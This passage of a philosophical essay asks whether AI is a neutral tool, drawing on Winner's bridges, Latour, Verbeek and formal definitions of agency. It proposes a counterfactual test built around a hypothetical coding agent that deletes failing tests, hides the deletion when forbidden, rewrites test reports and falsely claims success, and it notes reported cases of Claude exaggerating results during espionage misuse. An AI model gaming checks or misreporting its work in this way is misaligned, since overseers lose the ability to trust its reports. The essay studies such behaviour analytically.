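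Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reduces the argument for value-neutrality to two premises. The first is that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that people can't do this. Miller rejects the first because a value may be present without anyone recognising it. High bars between the seats of a city bench keep homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never notice what the bars are for.

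Heyndels replies that an expert could still find what most people miss, and attacks the second premise instead. Someone made a hammer to do a job, so it is more than a lump of wood and metal. We call it a bad hammer if it does the job badly, and physics has no term for that. Historians can often discover what a thing was made for, and if its purpose was cruel, they have found the kind of value Pitt was looking for. On Miller's test for such cases, an artefact embodies a value if it has a physical feature that some value-laden function requires and that nothing else could reasonably justify. Spikes on a bench probably pass this test. The bars are less clear, since they also help elderly people stand up.

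Heyndels's reply seems right, but Pitt's argument would do little to support the extension view even if it succeeded. A value is something people endorse, while a danger is a capacity to cause harm, which an object such as arsenic can have without containing anybody's values. The critics' conclusion is also limited. Heyndels treats neutrality as the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample, such as a bench with spikes, refutes it, but we can't conclude anything about chatbots from that example.

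### Winner's bridges

Pitt's bridge example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner objected that people who talk only about tools and uses overlook what designers settle before anybody uses the thing. His main example was the parkways that the public official Robert Moses built on Long Island, near New York City. About 200 unusually low bridges cross them, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. The bridges block buses even when nobody misuses them.

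Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro relied on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had noticed the low bridges while driving and measured one with a yardstick. Joerges objects that American parkways almost always barred buses and lorries, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out. People could also reach the beaches by other routes.

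The historian Thomas Campanella later compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021). NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. City Journal reports a less sinister explanation from the historian Kenneth Jackson, who says the landscape architect in charge of the bridges attributed their height to cost. It also mentions a 1937 timetable with several daily bus routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

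The bridges were low, but the evidence that Moses meant them to exclude anyone comes mainly from one engineer's recollection decades later. His intention matters less to the question of where danger lies than it might seem, because a nine-foot bridge stops a twelve-foot bus whatever its builder had in mind. The timetable weakens Winner's example more than the doubt about intention does, because it suggests that the bridges kept fewer people from the beach than he supposed.

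Winner has better cases. In the 1880s, the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for a factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then they had destroyed the skilled workers' union. McCormick intended that harm, although the people who ran the machines were only making castings.

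The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, did harm that nobody seems to have intended. It cut the cost of a ton of tomatoes by five to seven dollars, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could afford one. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Growers did choose to buy harvesters and stop hiring pickers, so someone who thinks tools are neutral can still attribute the harm to use. But "use" then covers the reorganisation of a whole industry, which is much more than what a driver does with a harvester in a field.

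Winner also thinks some technologies have political effects before anyone uses them. A state that owns an atom bomb has to keep it under a strict chain of command, even if it never drops the bomb.

### Latour's gunman and Verbeek's parents

In these examples people know what they want, and the technology helps or hinders them. The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that a technology could also change what they want. Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, rejected both the idea that a gun is a neutral means and the idea that the gun itself does the killing. He argued that a person and a gun together form a new actor, whose goal may differ from the person's original goal. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, describes someone who wants to express anger at another person and, with a gun to hand, kills them. In another of his examples, somebody buys a microwave oven to prepare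 meals quickly, and members of the household may end up regularly eating ready meals alone.

Latour didn't think that guns have minds. The editors' introduction to his *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explains that on this approach machines do not think or decide as people do, though they often play a comparable role. So the extension view's claim about thinking could be true even if Latour is right. But he denies that people always form a goal first and then choose a tool to carry it out.

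According to FutureLearn's account of Latour, opponents of gun control regard a gun as an efficient way to do something that other weapons could also do. This factual claim would be true if people without guns killed about as often by other means, and personal experience can't show whether they do. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the experience of Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager made him feel like a superhero. Canada was sure that he would eventually shoot if he kept carrying it. Both accounts are probably accurate, so Latour's new actor is best seen as a tendency that is stronger in some people and places than in others. One would measure it by comparing how often similar quarrels end in death with and without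 a gun.

Verbeek's work bears more directly on the extension view, because he thinks even a tool that becomes an extension of the body affects what its user perceives and does. Instruments hide some things while making others easier to see. An infrared camera, for instance, reveals whether a tree is healthy but loses most of what the naked eye would see.

Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, applies this idea to the scans that Dutch clinics routinely offer to expectant parents. At 11 weeks a fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it looks as large as a newborn and seems to float free of its mother's body. Parents come to see it as a separate person. The scan also measures the thickness of the back of the neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so the fetus becomes a possible patient too. The parents may then have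 to decide whether to have a further test, which at the time carried about a 1 in 250 risk of miscarriage, and whether to end the pregnancy. Refusing the scan is also a decision, in a society that expects parents to accept it. The scanner's designers need not have intended any of this, and many parents only wanted to see their child.

The example persuasively explains how a choice arises, but Verbeek's evidence about what parents then choose is thin. He cites a single newspaper report for his claim that the later scan, at 20 weeks, appears to have increased abortions of fetuses with less severe defects such as a harelip. He also accepts that a technology's effects depend on its setting. Inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter as equipment for people who were hard of hearing or blind, and the telephone changed social life only because others used it to talk at a distance. A defender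 of neutrality could add that ultrasound would have different effects in a country that banned abortion. But parents choose neither the law nor the scanner, so this doesn't show that the effects come from how parents use it.

### What counts as use

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "use". In the narrow sense, the use of a tool is what its operator does with it or asks of it. In the wide sense, it is everything people do with the tool, including designing, training, selling and deploying it.

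In the narrow sense, the claim that a tool's dangers lie only in its use is a factual one, and one can test it by keeping the use the same and changing the tool. If two people drive the same way and have the same crash, but only the one without airbags dies, part of the danger lay in the car. *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* (Elavsky, 2025) makes a similar point about seat belts, which save lives whether or not someone drives well. Elavsky, who studies the design of tools for making charts accessible, agrees that AI is a tool and that it matters how people use it, but objects to the idea that nothing else matters. Cars also damage the climate, and American cities have become almost impossible to walk in since their invention, however carefully each person drives. The narrow claim is therefore false of cars, and calling AI a tool gives no reason to believe it of AI.

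In the wide sense, the claim is close to true by definition, because people make every artefact before it can do anything. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) comes near to this position. It calls AI a "human-directed tool" and attributes whatever present AI systems produce, even random or mistaken output, mainly to design choices. That claim fits a system whether it does what its designers wanted or something they never imagined. Rehak makes an exception for a future artificial general intelligence, but the wide claim doesn't need one. Even if an AI escaped from its developers and killed the people who tried to switch it off, somebody would have built it. Because no evidence could refute the wide claim, it can't reassure anyone that this won't happen.

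Not everything that results from making something counts as its use. People bred dogs from wolves, but an unprovoked bite from a stray is not something people do with dogs.

The wide claim still matters in practice because companies and governments decide what to build and sell. Heyndels rejects neutrality but insists that people are to blame, including designers who should have known better. The narrow claim tends to direct attention away from designers. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), neutrality seems to absolve inventors of the ill effects of what they make. A company that calls its product "just a tool" can benefit from both senses. The statement sounds undeniable because people make and direct tools, and it helps the company because listeners take it to mean that only users can do harm.

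Schlienger uses the wide sense, counting programmers, inventors and hardware designers among the people whose thinking goes on in a machine. He does not want to excuse companies. He blames the harms of AI on "(sloppy) human thinking" and concludes that we need to rethink how we develop it. One problem he mentions is that a language model can favour the views of those who already hold power, which it may do without any user asking it to.

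But Schlienger's argument works only with the narrow sense, or something close to it. He treats dangers that lie in what we do with AI as an alternative to AI doing things to us, but in the wide sense both can be true at once. Careless engineers might build a system that harms people in a way neither they nor its users wanted. The harm would result from what people had done with AI, and AI would also have done something to people, at least in the sense that an avalanche does. Whether that would count as an action depends on what agency requires, but people would need protection from it either way. To exclude such cases, Schlienger would have to show that harmful behaviour always follows somebody's request or plan. His premise that code is a human language doesn't show this, since people can write a sentence or a program with consequences they never wanted.

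### Thinking and danger

Inferring danger from non-human thinking is just as hard. A guide dog thinks for itself, and its owner is safer because it will refuse a command to walk into traffic. A system can also be dangerous without thinking. Rehak mentions the trading crashes of 2012, which he attributes to complex randomness or error. The best known of them involved faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital. Few people would say that the software had a mind of its own, but it sent out a flood of unwanted orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour.

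Whether a system does its own thinking and whether its harm follows someone's intention are therefore separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs.

| | Somebody intended the harm | Nobody intended the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **All the thinking is human** | A man attacks his neighbour with a hammer | Builders insulate a school with asbestos, and the caretaker gets cancer |
| **A non-human does some of the thinking** | An owner sets a guard dog on a visitor | A dog attacks a passer-by while its owner calls it back |

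The extension view puts AI in the top row and the other view puts it in the bottom row, but the row doesn't determine which column a particular harm belongs in. The column makes a large difference to prevention. Deterring or stopping the man with the hammer and the owner of the guard dog may be enough to prevent the attacks on the left. Deterrence would not have helped the caretaker, because nobody was trying to hurt anyone. Somebody had to keep asbestos out of the school, just as somebody has to put the other dog on a lead.

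People can contribute to harms they don't intend. An owner who trains a dog to be aggressive and leaves the gate open may not want it to bite the postman, but the bite would result partly from the training. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning are in a similar position, since they choose what to reward but not everything the model learns to do.

The row matters too, mainly in the right-hand column. Asbestos generally stays where builders seal it, whereas a dog may dig under a fence. If an AI system can work out new ways to reach a goal, its developers will find it harder to foresee what it might do, and precautions that once worked may stop working. This is the best reason to consider the nature of AI when judging its dangers. But the relevant ability is finding a way round an obstacle, which a system might be able to do even if philosophers decided that all its thinking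 was an extension of ours. An investigator tracing the source of a particular harm would have to ask what the user requested, what the developers were trying to build, and what the system did.

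## What it takes to act, and how to test a system for it

We need some idea of what acting involves to distinguish what a system did from what merely happened after a person switched it on. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of agency, and today's AI agents meet only the loose ones.

### Definitions of agency, from strict to loose

Margaryan's standard is among the strictest, since it requires an agent to examine its own thinking. Philosophers more often define agency as the capacity for intentional action, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call the standard theory. On this theory, an action is something explained by the agent's mental states. A woman acts when she walks to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside, but not when she slips on the kitchen floor. Whether a language model can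 act in this sense depends on whether anything in it counts as a want or a belief, and people who disagree about AI agency usually disagree about that too.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle repeat other critics' objection that definitions modelled on adult thinking risk excluding children. A two-year-old can't examine their own motives but can pull their brother's hair. So failing Margaryan's standard shows that a system isn't answerable for its conduct as an adult is, but not that it can't do anything to anyone.

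*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets three conditions for a different kind of definition, one based on living things. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself, and so mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality). Its own needs must determine what is good or bad for it (normativity). It must also be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and regulate them according to those needs (interactional asymmetry). A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism keeps rebuilding the cell and its membrane, and this process makes sugar good for the bacterium and some other chemicals poisonous. The bacterium steers towards the sugar and away from the poisons.

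Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and largely fails the third. People build it and keep it running, and its own activity does not change it. The training penalty comes from outside, and nothing the model does puts its existence at risk. It also runs only when prompted, and the prompt and the weights determine its output, apart from chance. They concede that this last point is weaker for AI agents, whose own output becomes part of their next input. But they say that a model carries out *operations*, whose purpose someone else supplies, rather than actions, which serve an agent's own purpose.

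This definition explains why poison is bad for a bacterium while nothing is bad for a thermostat, but it is a poor guide to danger. It implies that the simplest cells act and that the most capable AI agents don't. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, draws a similar line between the drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, and the narrow targets people program into machines. Replying to readers, Boudry grants that a model might learn to imitate self-preservation from human writing, and that the imitation could be "behaviorally indistinguishable" from the real thing. He would limit long-running autonomous agents whether or not their agency is genuine. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise warn against assuming that most of the risk disappears once people stop believing the hype.

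*A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) separates conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros combine. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to regenerate the structures that hold it together, goal-directedness as a bias towards staying viable, and agency as the anticipatory adjustment of a system's interactions with its environment. The aim is to replace a yes-or-no verdict with claims that experiments could refute, for artificial systems as well as cells.

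The philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less. We can predict what a chess program will do from the physics of its chips, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called the third method the *intentional stance*, and held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps us predict it. By that standard, many AI agents already have goals. The easiest way to predict what a coding agent will do next is often to assume that it is trying to get the tests to pass. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Boudry quotes, similarly defends talk of AI motivations because "it's useful and predictive". But Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that on this view there is no truth about whether a system is an agent apart from how well that description fits.

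Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders left mental states out altogether. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require three things:

- interactivity, meaning that the system changes state in response to a stimulus;
- autonomy, meaning that it can change state without one;
- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether a system has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. An observer who looks at a language model's fixed weights will find no adaptability, but one who looks only at the conversation will find some, because a user can teach the model a new notation and then get answers in it. Similarly, an AI agent that works for hours after a single request is autonomous if the observer counts the software that runs its commands as part of the agent.

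Barandiaran and Almendros find this approach too liberal, because it counts any output as an action. They say a person acts when reaching for a bicycle, but not when the wind blows them towards it. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defines an agent even more loosely, as "any vector of change", including chemicals. She reserves "moral agent" for those whom a society holds responsible, and describes chatbots built on language models as "by no means autonomous".

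People can agree on what a coding agent did and still disagree about whether it acted, so definitions of action that come with an experiment are more useful.

### Would the system change course?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing what to do (its policy) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

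Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore try to go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should switch to the left. It should also switch if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, because it then reaches the right-hand square more often by aiming left.

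Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure:

1. List the variables that matter, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. For each variable, identify the rule that governs it, such as the slipperiness of the ice.
3. Change one rule at a time while holding the others fixed, and give the system a chance to learn about the change. If its way of choosing changes too, this is evidence that the choice is a decision.
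4. Cut the links between variables to find out what the system is after. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat a controller trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Its policy is usually frozen after training, so it would also keep cooling a cold room, and only the controller together with its training counts as an agent.

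When the building changes, an engineer has to understand the change and work out a new design to adapt the thermostat. Adapting the controller only requires someone to rerun the training program in the changed building, and nobody needs to know what the new policy should be. The engineer's thinking therefore explains much more of the thermostat's success than anyone's thinking explains of the controller's, and this difference matters to the extension view.

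AI agents can also adapt without retraining. Suppose the software around a coding agent swaps the effects of two commands, so that "save" deletes a file and "delete" saves it. A simple script would keep deleting files. An agent that reads the result of each command may notice that files are vanishing and switch to "delete". To that extent, it meets the definition on its own.

The procedure can also detect when a system influences people. Recommender systems, which choose what to show users of a website, might earn more clicks by nudging users towards extreme views, which are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not work if developers build the user model from past users' behaviour. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change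 the predicted clicks, and training would produce a different recommender. By their definition, the recommender would still influence its users in a goal-directed way, whether or not its developers wanted it to.

Other researchers do not consider how a system was created. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about facts it cannot observe directly. One can interpret even a machine with no outputs this way, so this approach is less useful for explaining harm.

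### How well does a goal predict what the system does?

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a particular goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

The first step is to decide what someone pursuing a goal would do. Real agents make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues use a whole family of imaginary agents with different levels of competence. When each agent makes a single choice, it picks option *d* in situation *s* with probability

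*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* × *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *U*(*d*′, *s*)),

where *U* is the value of an option for the goal and the sum runs over all the options *d*′. If *β* is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score of the real system is

max over *β* of the average of Σ [log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of options, the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over what it actually does. The first term measures how well the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the system, and the second how well random guessing would. The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the *nat*.

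Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it (worth +1) 90% of the time and away from it (worth −1) the other 10%. The best-fitting imaginary agent also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, which requires *β* = log 3, or about 1.1. The average of log *q* is then 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 50% of the time scores zero, because the goal predicts its choices no better than a coin flip does. At 80% the score is 0.19, and at 100% it is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

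A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, since the formula allows *β* to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely it is that a system's success or failure at a goal is accidental. The score grows with the number of decisions because more decisions provide more evidence. Ten separate choices like the mouse's would give about 3.7 nats.

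They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the score of a perfect agent fell too, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

These are toy cases, and applying the measure to a language model would be much harder. The investigator must be able to run different policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be too large to carry out. The choice of what to measure also matters a great deal. Any system that always responds the same way gets a maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on its own text would have little point.

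Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are rather artificial, such as a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Their better objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some more specific than others. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same behaviour until somebody offers it other food. Similarly, a coding agent that gets its tests to pass might be pursuing a working program, a high score or the user's approval.

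They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but that program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and researchers who look for goals usually examine a network's activity while it runs. Still, it is a good reason not to expect that a system's goals can be easily read from its weights.

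### Whose goal is it?

Neither formal account shows whose goal a system is pursuing. A courier who delivers nine parcels out of ten gets the same score whether they love the work or only follow orders. MacDermott and colleagues note that some agents take an instruction as part of their input, and that a measurement must include the instruction to fully capture how goal-directed those agents are. An agent that did whatever anyone told it could therefore score very highly, as the extension view predicts a good tool would.

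Kenton and colleagues' method has a related difficulty. When applied to a person and a robot that both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as an error and hope to correct it. But someone who holds the extension view could say the result is correct, because a perfectly helpful robot is part of its owner's agency.

For the dispute about danger, it is more useful to ask what a system's goal depends on than whether the goal is the system's "own". "Own" might mean that the system came up with the goal, but people get many of their goals from their genes and parents. It could also mean that the system has a stake in the outcome, as Boudry requires, but a system without one can still do damage. If a harmful goal changes whenever the user's request changes, controlling requests will prevent the harm. If it doesn't, someone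 will have to change the training or the system's access to the world.

### The counterfactual test

An investigator can find out with a *counterfactual test*, changing one thing and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. Suppose a company discovers that its coding agent sometimes deletes tests that a program fails and then reports that all the tests pass.

The investigator first varies the instruction and keeps the trained model the same. "Make all the tests pass" is a careless request, because deleting the failing tests arguably satisfies it. The investigator also tries "fix the program so that it passes the tests" and "fix the program and do not change the tests". Each instruction is given in several wordings and run many times, because the model's output is partly random. If the agent deletes tests in 30 runs out of 100 after the careless request and in none after the explicit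 ban, the behaviour depends on the instruction. If it still deletes them in 28 runs out of 100 after the ban, the careless request doesn't explain the behaviour.

The test needs two controls. An agent that can't fix the program may behave differently from one that can, so the investigator should measure the agent's ability separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a model is capable of, and then how fully it uses those abilities for a given task. The investigator should also check that nobody else has inserted an instruction, for example in a web page the agent reads.

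The investigator then keeps the instruction the same and varies the reward, using two copies of the model from the same starting point. Developers reward one copy when its program passes the visible tests, and the other only when its program also passes hidden tests that the agent can't alter. Both copies then get the same request. If only the first deletes tests, the training is responsible. The developers chose the reward as a proxy for good programs, so deleting tests is a case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way they did not intend. Usually only the developer can run this experiment, and it may be expensive for a large model. If neither change makes a difference, the cause may lie in the original training text or in a lack of skill.

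A car with a sticking accelerator would give much the same results. It speeds up regardless of what the driver does, the fault comes from the factory, and nobody wanted it. To tell an AI agent from a faulty car, the investigator has to check whether the agent registers that an act is outside its instructions, meaning that the limit affects how the agent goes about the act. This need not involve consciousness.

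Asking the agent afterwards is the easiest check and the least reliable. As Barandiaran and Almendros observe, language models can often find errors in their earlier output when asked but don't notice them unprompted, so a correct answer later doesn't show that the agent registered anything at the time. Notes it wrote while working are better evidence, though they may not reflect what produced the behaviour. A better test still is to change the limit and watch what happens. If the agent deletes tests openly when its instructions allow it but disguises the deletion when they forbid it, it is responding to the ban without obeying it. Borrowing from Kenton and colleagues, the investigator can also change what the agent's actions achieve, for instance by making the test files impossible to delete. An agent might then look for another way to reach its goal, such as rewriting the program that reports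 the results, which a sticking accelerator would not do.

Behaviour in these tests is easy to over-interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, since behaving well may also serve a system with bad aims. It also describes the evidence for deliberate "AI scheming" as limited and often anecdotal, and calls for clear hypotheses and controls. Investigators should therefore write down what each view predicts before they run the test. The table lists the extension view's predictions, using "use" in the narrow sense, which covers only the operator.

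| Change or check | Extension view (narrow sense of "use") | Other view |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the instruction, keep the training fixed | Harmful behaviour appears when a request calls for it, and stops when the user clearly forbids it | Some harmful behaviour continues under very different requests, even when the user forbids it |
| Vary the reward, keep the instruction fixed | The system gets better or worse at what the user asked for, but does not pursue something else | What the system pursues changes with the reward, although the request is the same |
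| Check whether the system registers that an act is outside its instructions | Departures are misunderstandings or faults, and the system does not treat a forbidden act differently from a permitted one | In some departures the limit affects how the system acts, for example by leading it to hide what it does |
| Block the route it was using | It looks for another route only to what the user asked for | It sometimes finds another route to a result that nobody asked for |

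The extension view is easier to refute than the other view. It holds that *all* the dangers lie in use, so one well-controlled case of harmful behaviour that fits the right-hand column would, strictly speaking, refute it. The other view holds only that AI *can* act on people, which no number of obedient systems could rule out. Interpreting the results fairly therefore means considering how often such behaviour occurs and under what conditions, as well as whether it occurs at all.

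Results that matched the predictions in the right-hand column would show that controlling what users ask for is not enough to prevent the harm. They would not prove that a system does its own non-human thinking, since Schlienger could still describe whatever went on inside it as indirect human thinking. A defender of the extension view could also accept every prediction and reply that people chose the reward, but that defends only the wide claim, which no result could refute.

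### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, object to the whole idea of testing whether a system is an agent. They take four commonly accepted conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes:

- An agent needs a boundary, but a person with a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- It must be the source of its actions, but which part of a system counts as the source depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own method.
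- It must have a goal, but one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- It must adapt, but a program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in its rules does.

They conclude that agency exists only relative to a *reference frame*, the set of all these choices. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that describing something as a free agent means ignoring some of the physical links between events. For example, physicists who describe someone pushing a piston leave out whatever made the person push. Timaite and Castelle think agency is something people attribute to each other in social life, not a property that a model has more or less of. They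 add that AI companies have a motive to attribute agency to their products, since doing so can shift blame away from the companies.

The objection is largely correct about the word "agent", but it weakens the counterfactual test much less. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet all observers agree on whether two cars collided. Similarly, investigators might disagree about whether the agent is the model, the model and its software, or the whole company, but they could all count how many times the tests were deleted after the user had forbidden it.

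Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose between them by how well they predict or explain what happens. Assuming that the rock is trying to convince people it is a rock adds nothing to what an investigator could predict from its weight and shape. But if an investigator assumes that a coding agent is trying to make the test report look good, she might predict that it will rewrite the report when it can't delete the tests, and she can check whether it does. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such measures reveal an objective property, but they are willing to accept them as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

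The observer's choices still matter in deciding whether an agent "registers" a limit, or whether it wants a high score or a tidy report. Two careful people could watch the same hundred runs and disagree about that, but they would have less room to disagree about whether the behaviour stopped when the instruction changed.

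## Harm that follows from what people ask AI to do

Much of the harm people have suffered from AI began with somebody who wanted it. These cases are the best evidence for the extension view, because the system would have behaved differently if its user had asked for something else. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill each other than about AI wiping out humanity, and thinks any AI powerful enough to do that would also be intelligent enough to value us. That is a guess about future machines, and intelligent people do not always value one another. Plenty of evidence supports the worry about human use, though the person decides much more of what happens in some cases than in others.

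### Ordering the harm itself

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easy to edit any picture on the site by asking its chatbot, Grok. Many users asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a stricter definition and estimated that Grok produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The campaign group did not examine the requests, so its total may include pictures of invented people or of people who had consented.

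These images were made because a user typed a request and Grok carried it out, so explaining them requires no theory of machine agency. Propaganda and other persuasion that a user requests work the same way, as does most fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The largest category is malicious actors, and the vast majority of its incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is to make deepfake videos, which imitate real people.

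But the number of victims also depended on what X allowed. The company first limited image editing to paying users. In mid-January it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, though reporters still found ways around the block. Users presumably wanted the same pictures before and after these changes, so the Grok case mainly supports the wide sense of the claim that the danger lies in use.

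### Choosing the target

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few. People chose the targets and built the software that passed tasks to the model. The model then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, and collected and sorted information. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each attack.

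This also fits the claim that danger lies in use, since the model did not choose whom to spy on or why. It fits less well with the claim that AI does no thinking of its own, because the attackers did not work out most of the steps themselves. They also had to deceive the model, by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, because developers train models to refuse some requests. A user therefore has less complete control over such a system than over a hand tool.

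Several security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for anyone else to check its account, and the figure of 80 to 90% is the company's own. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance claiming to have found login details that didn't work, so people had to check what it told them.

This kind of misuse will probably become easier as agents gain more ways to act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse something, while others let it change something, for example by sending an email or making a payment. Over those 16 months, the share of use involving tools that change things rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone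 ran the tool. Most of the tools that change things are also for fairly harmless jobs, such as editing files.

### Setting only a goal

A user may also name a result and leave the method to the machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pricing program used by landlords that was marketed with the promise of "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and engaged in unlawful price fixing. A landlord could want higher rents without asking for price fixing. Köbis and colleagues suspected that such arrangements make cheating more tempting, because people can profit from a lie without having to state it.

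They tested this with a game in which participants in the United States saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls totaled 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, and the rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

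| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
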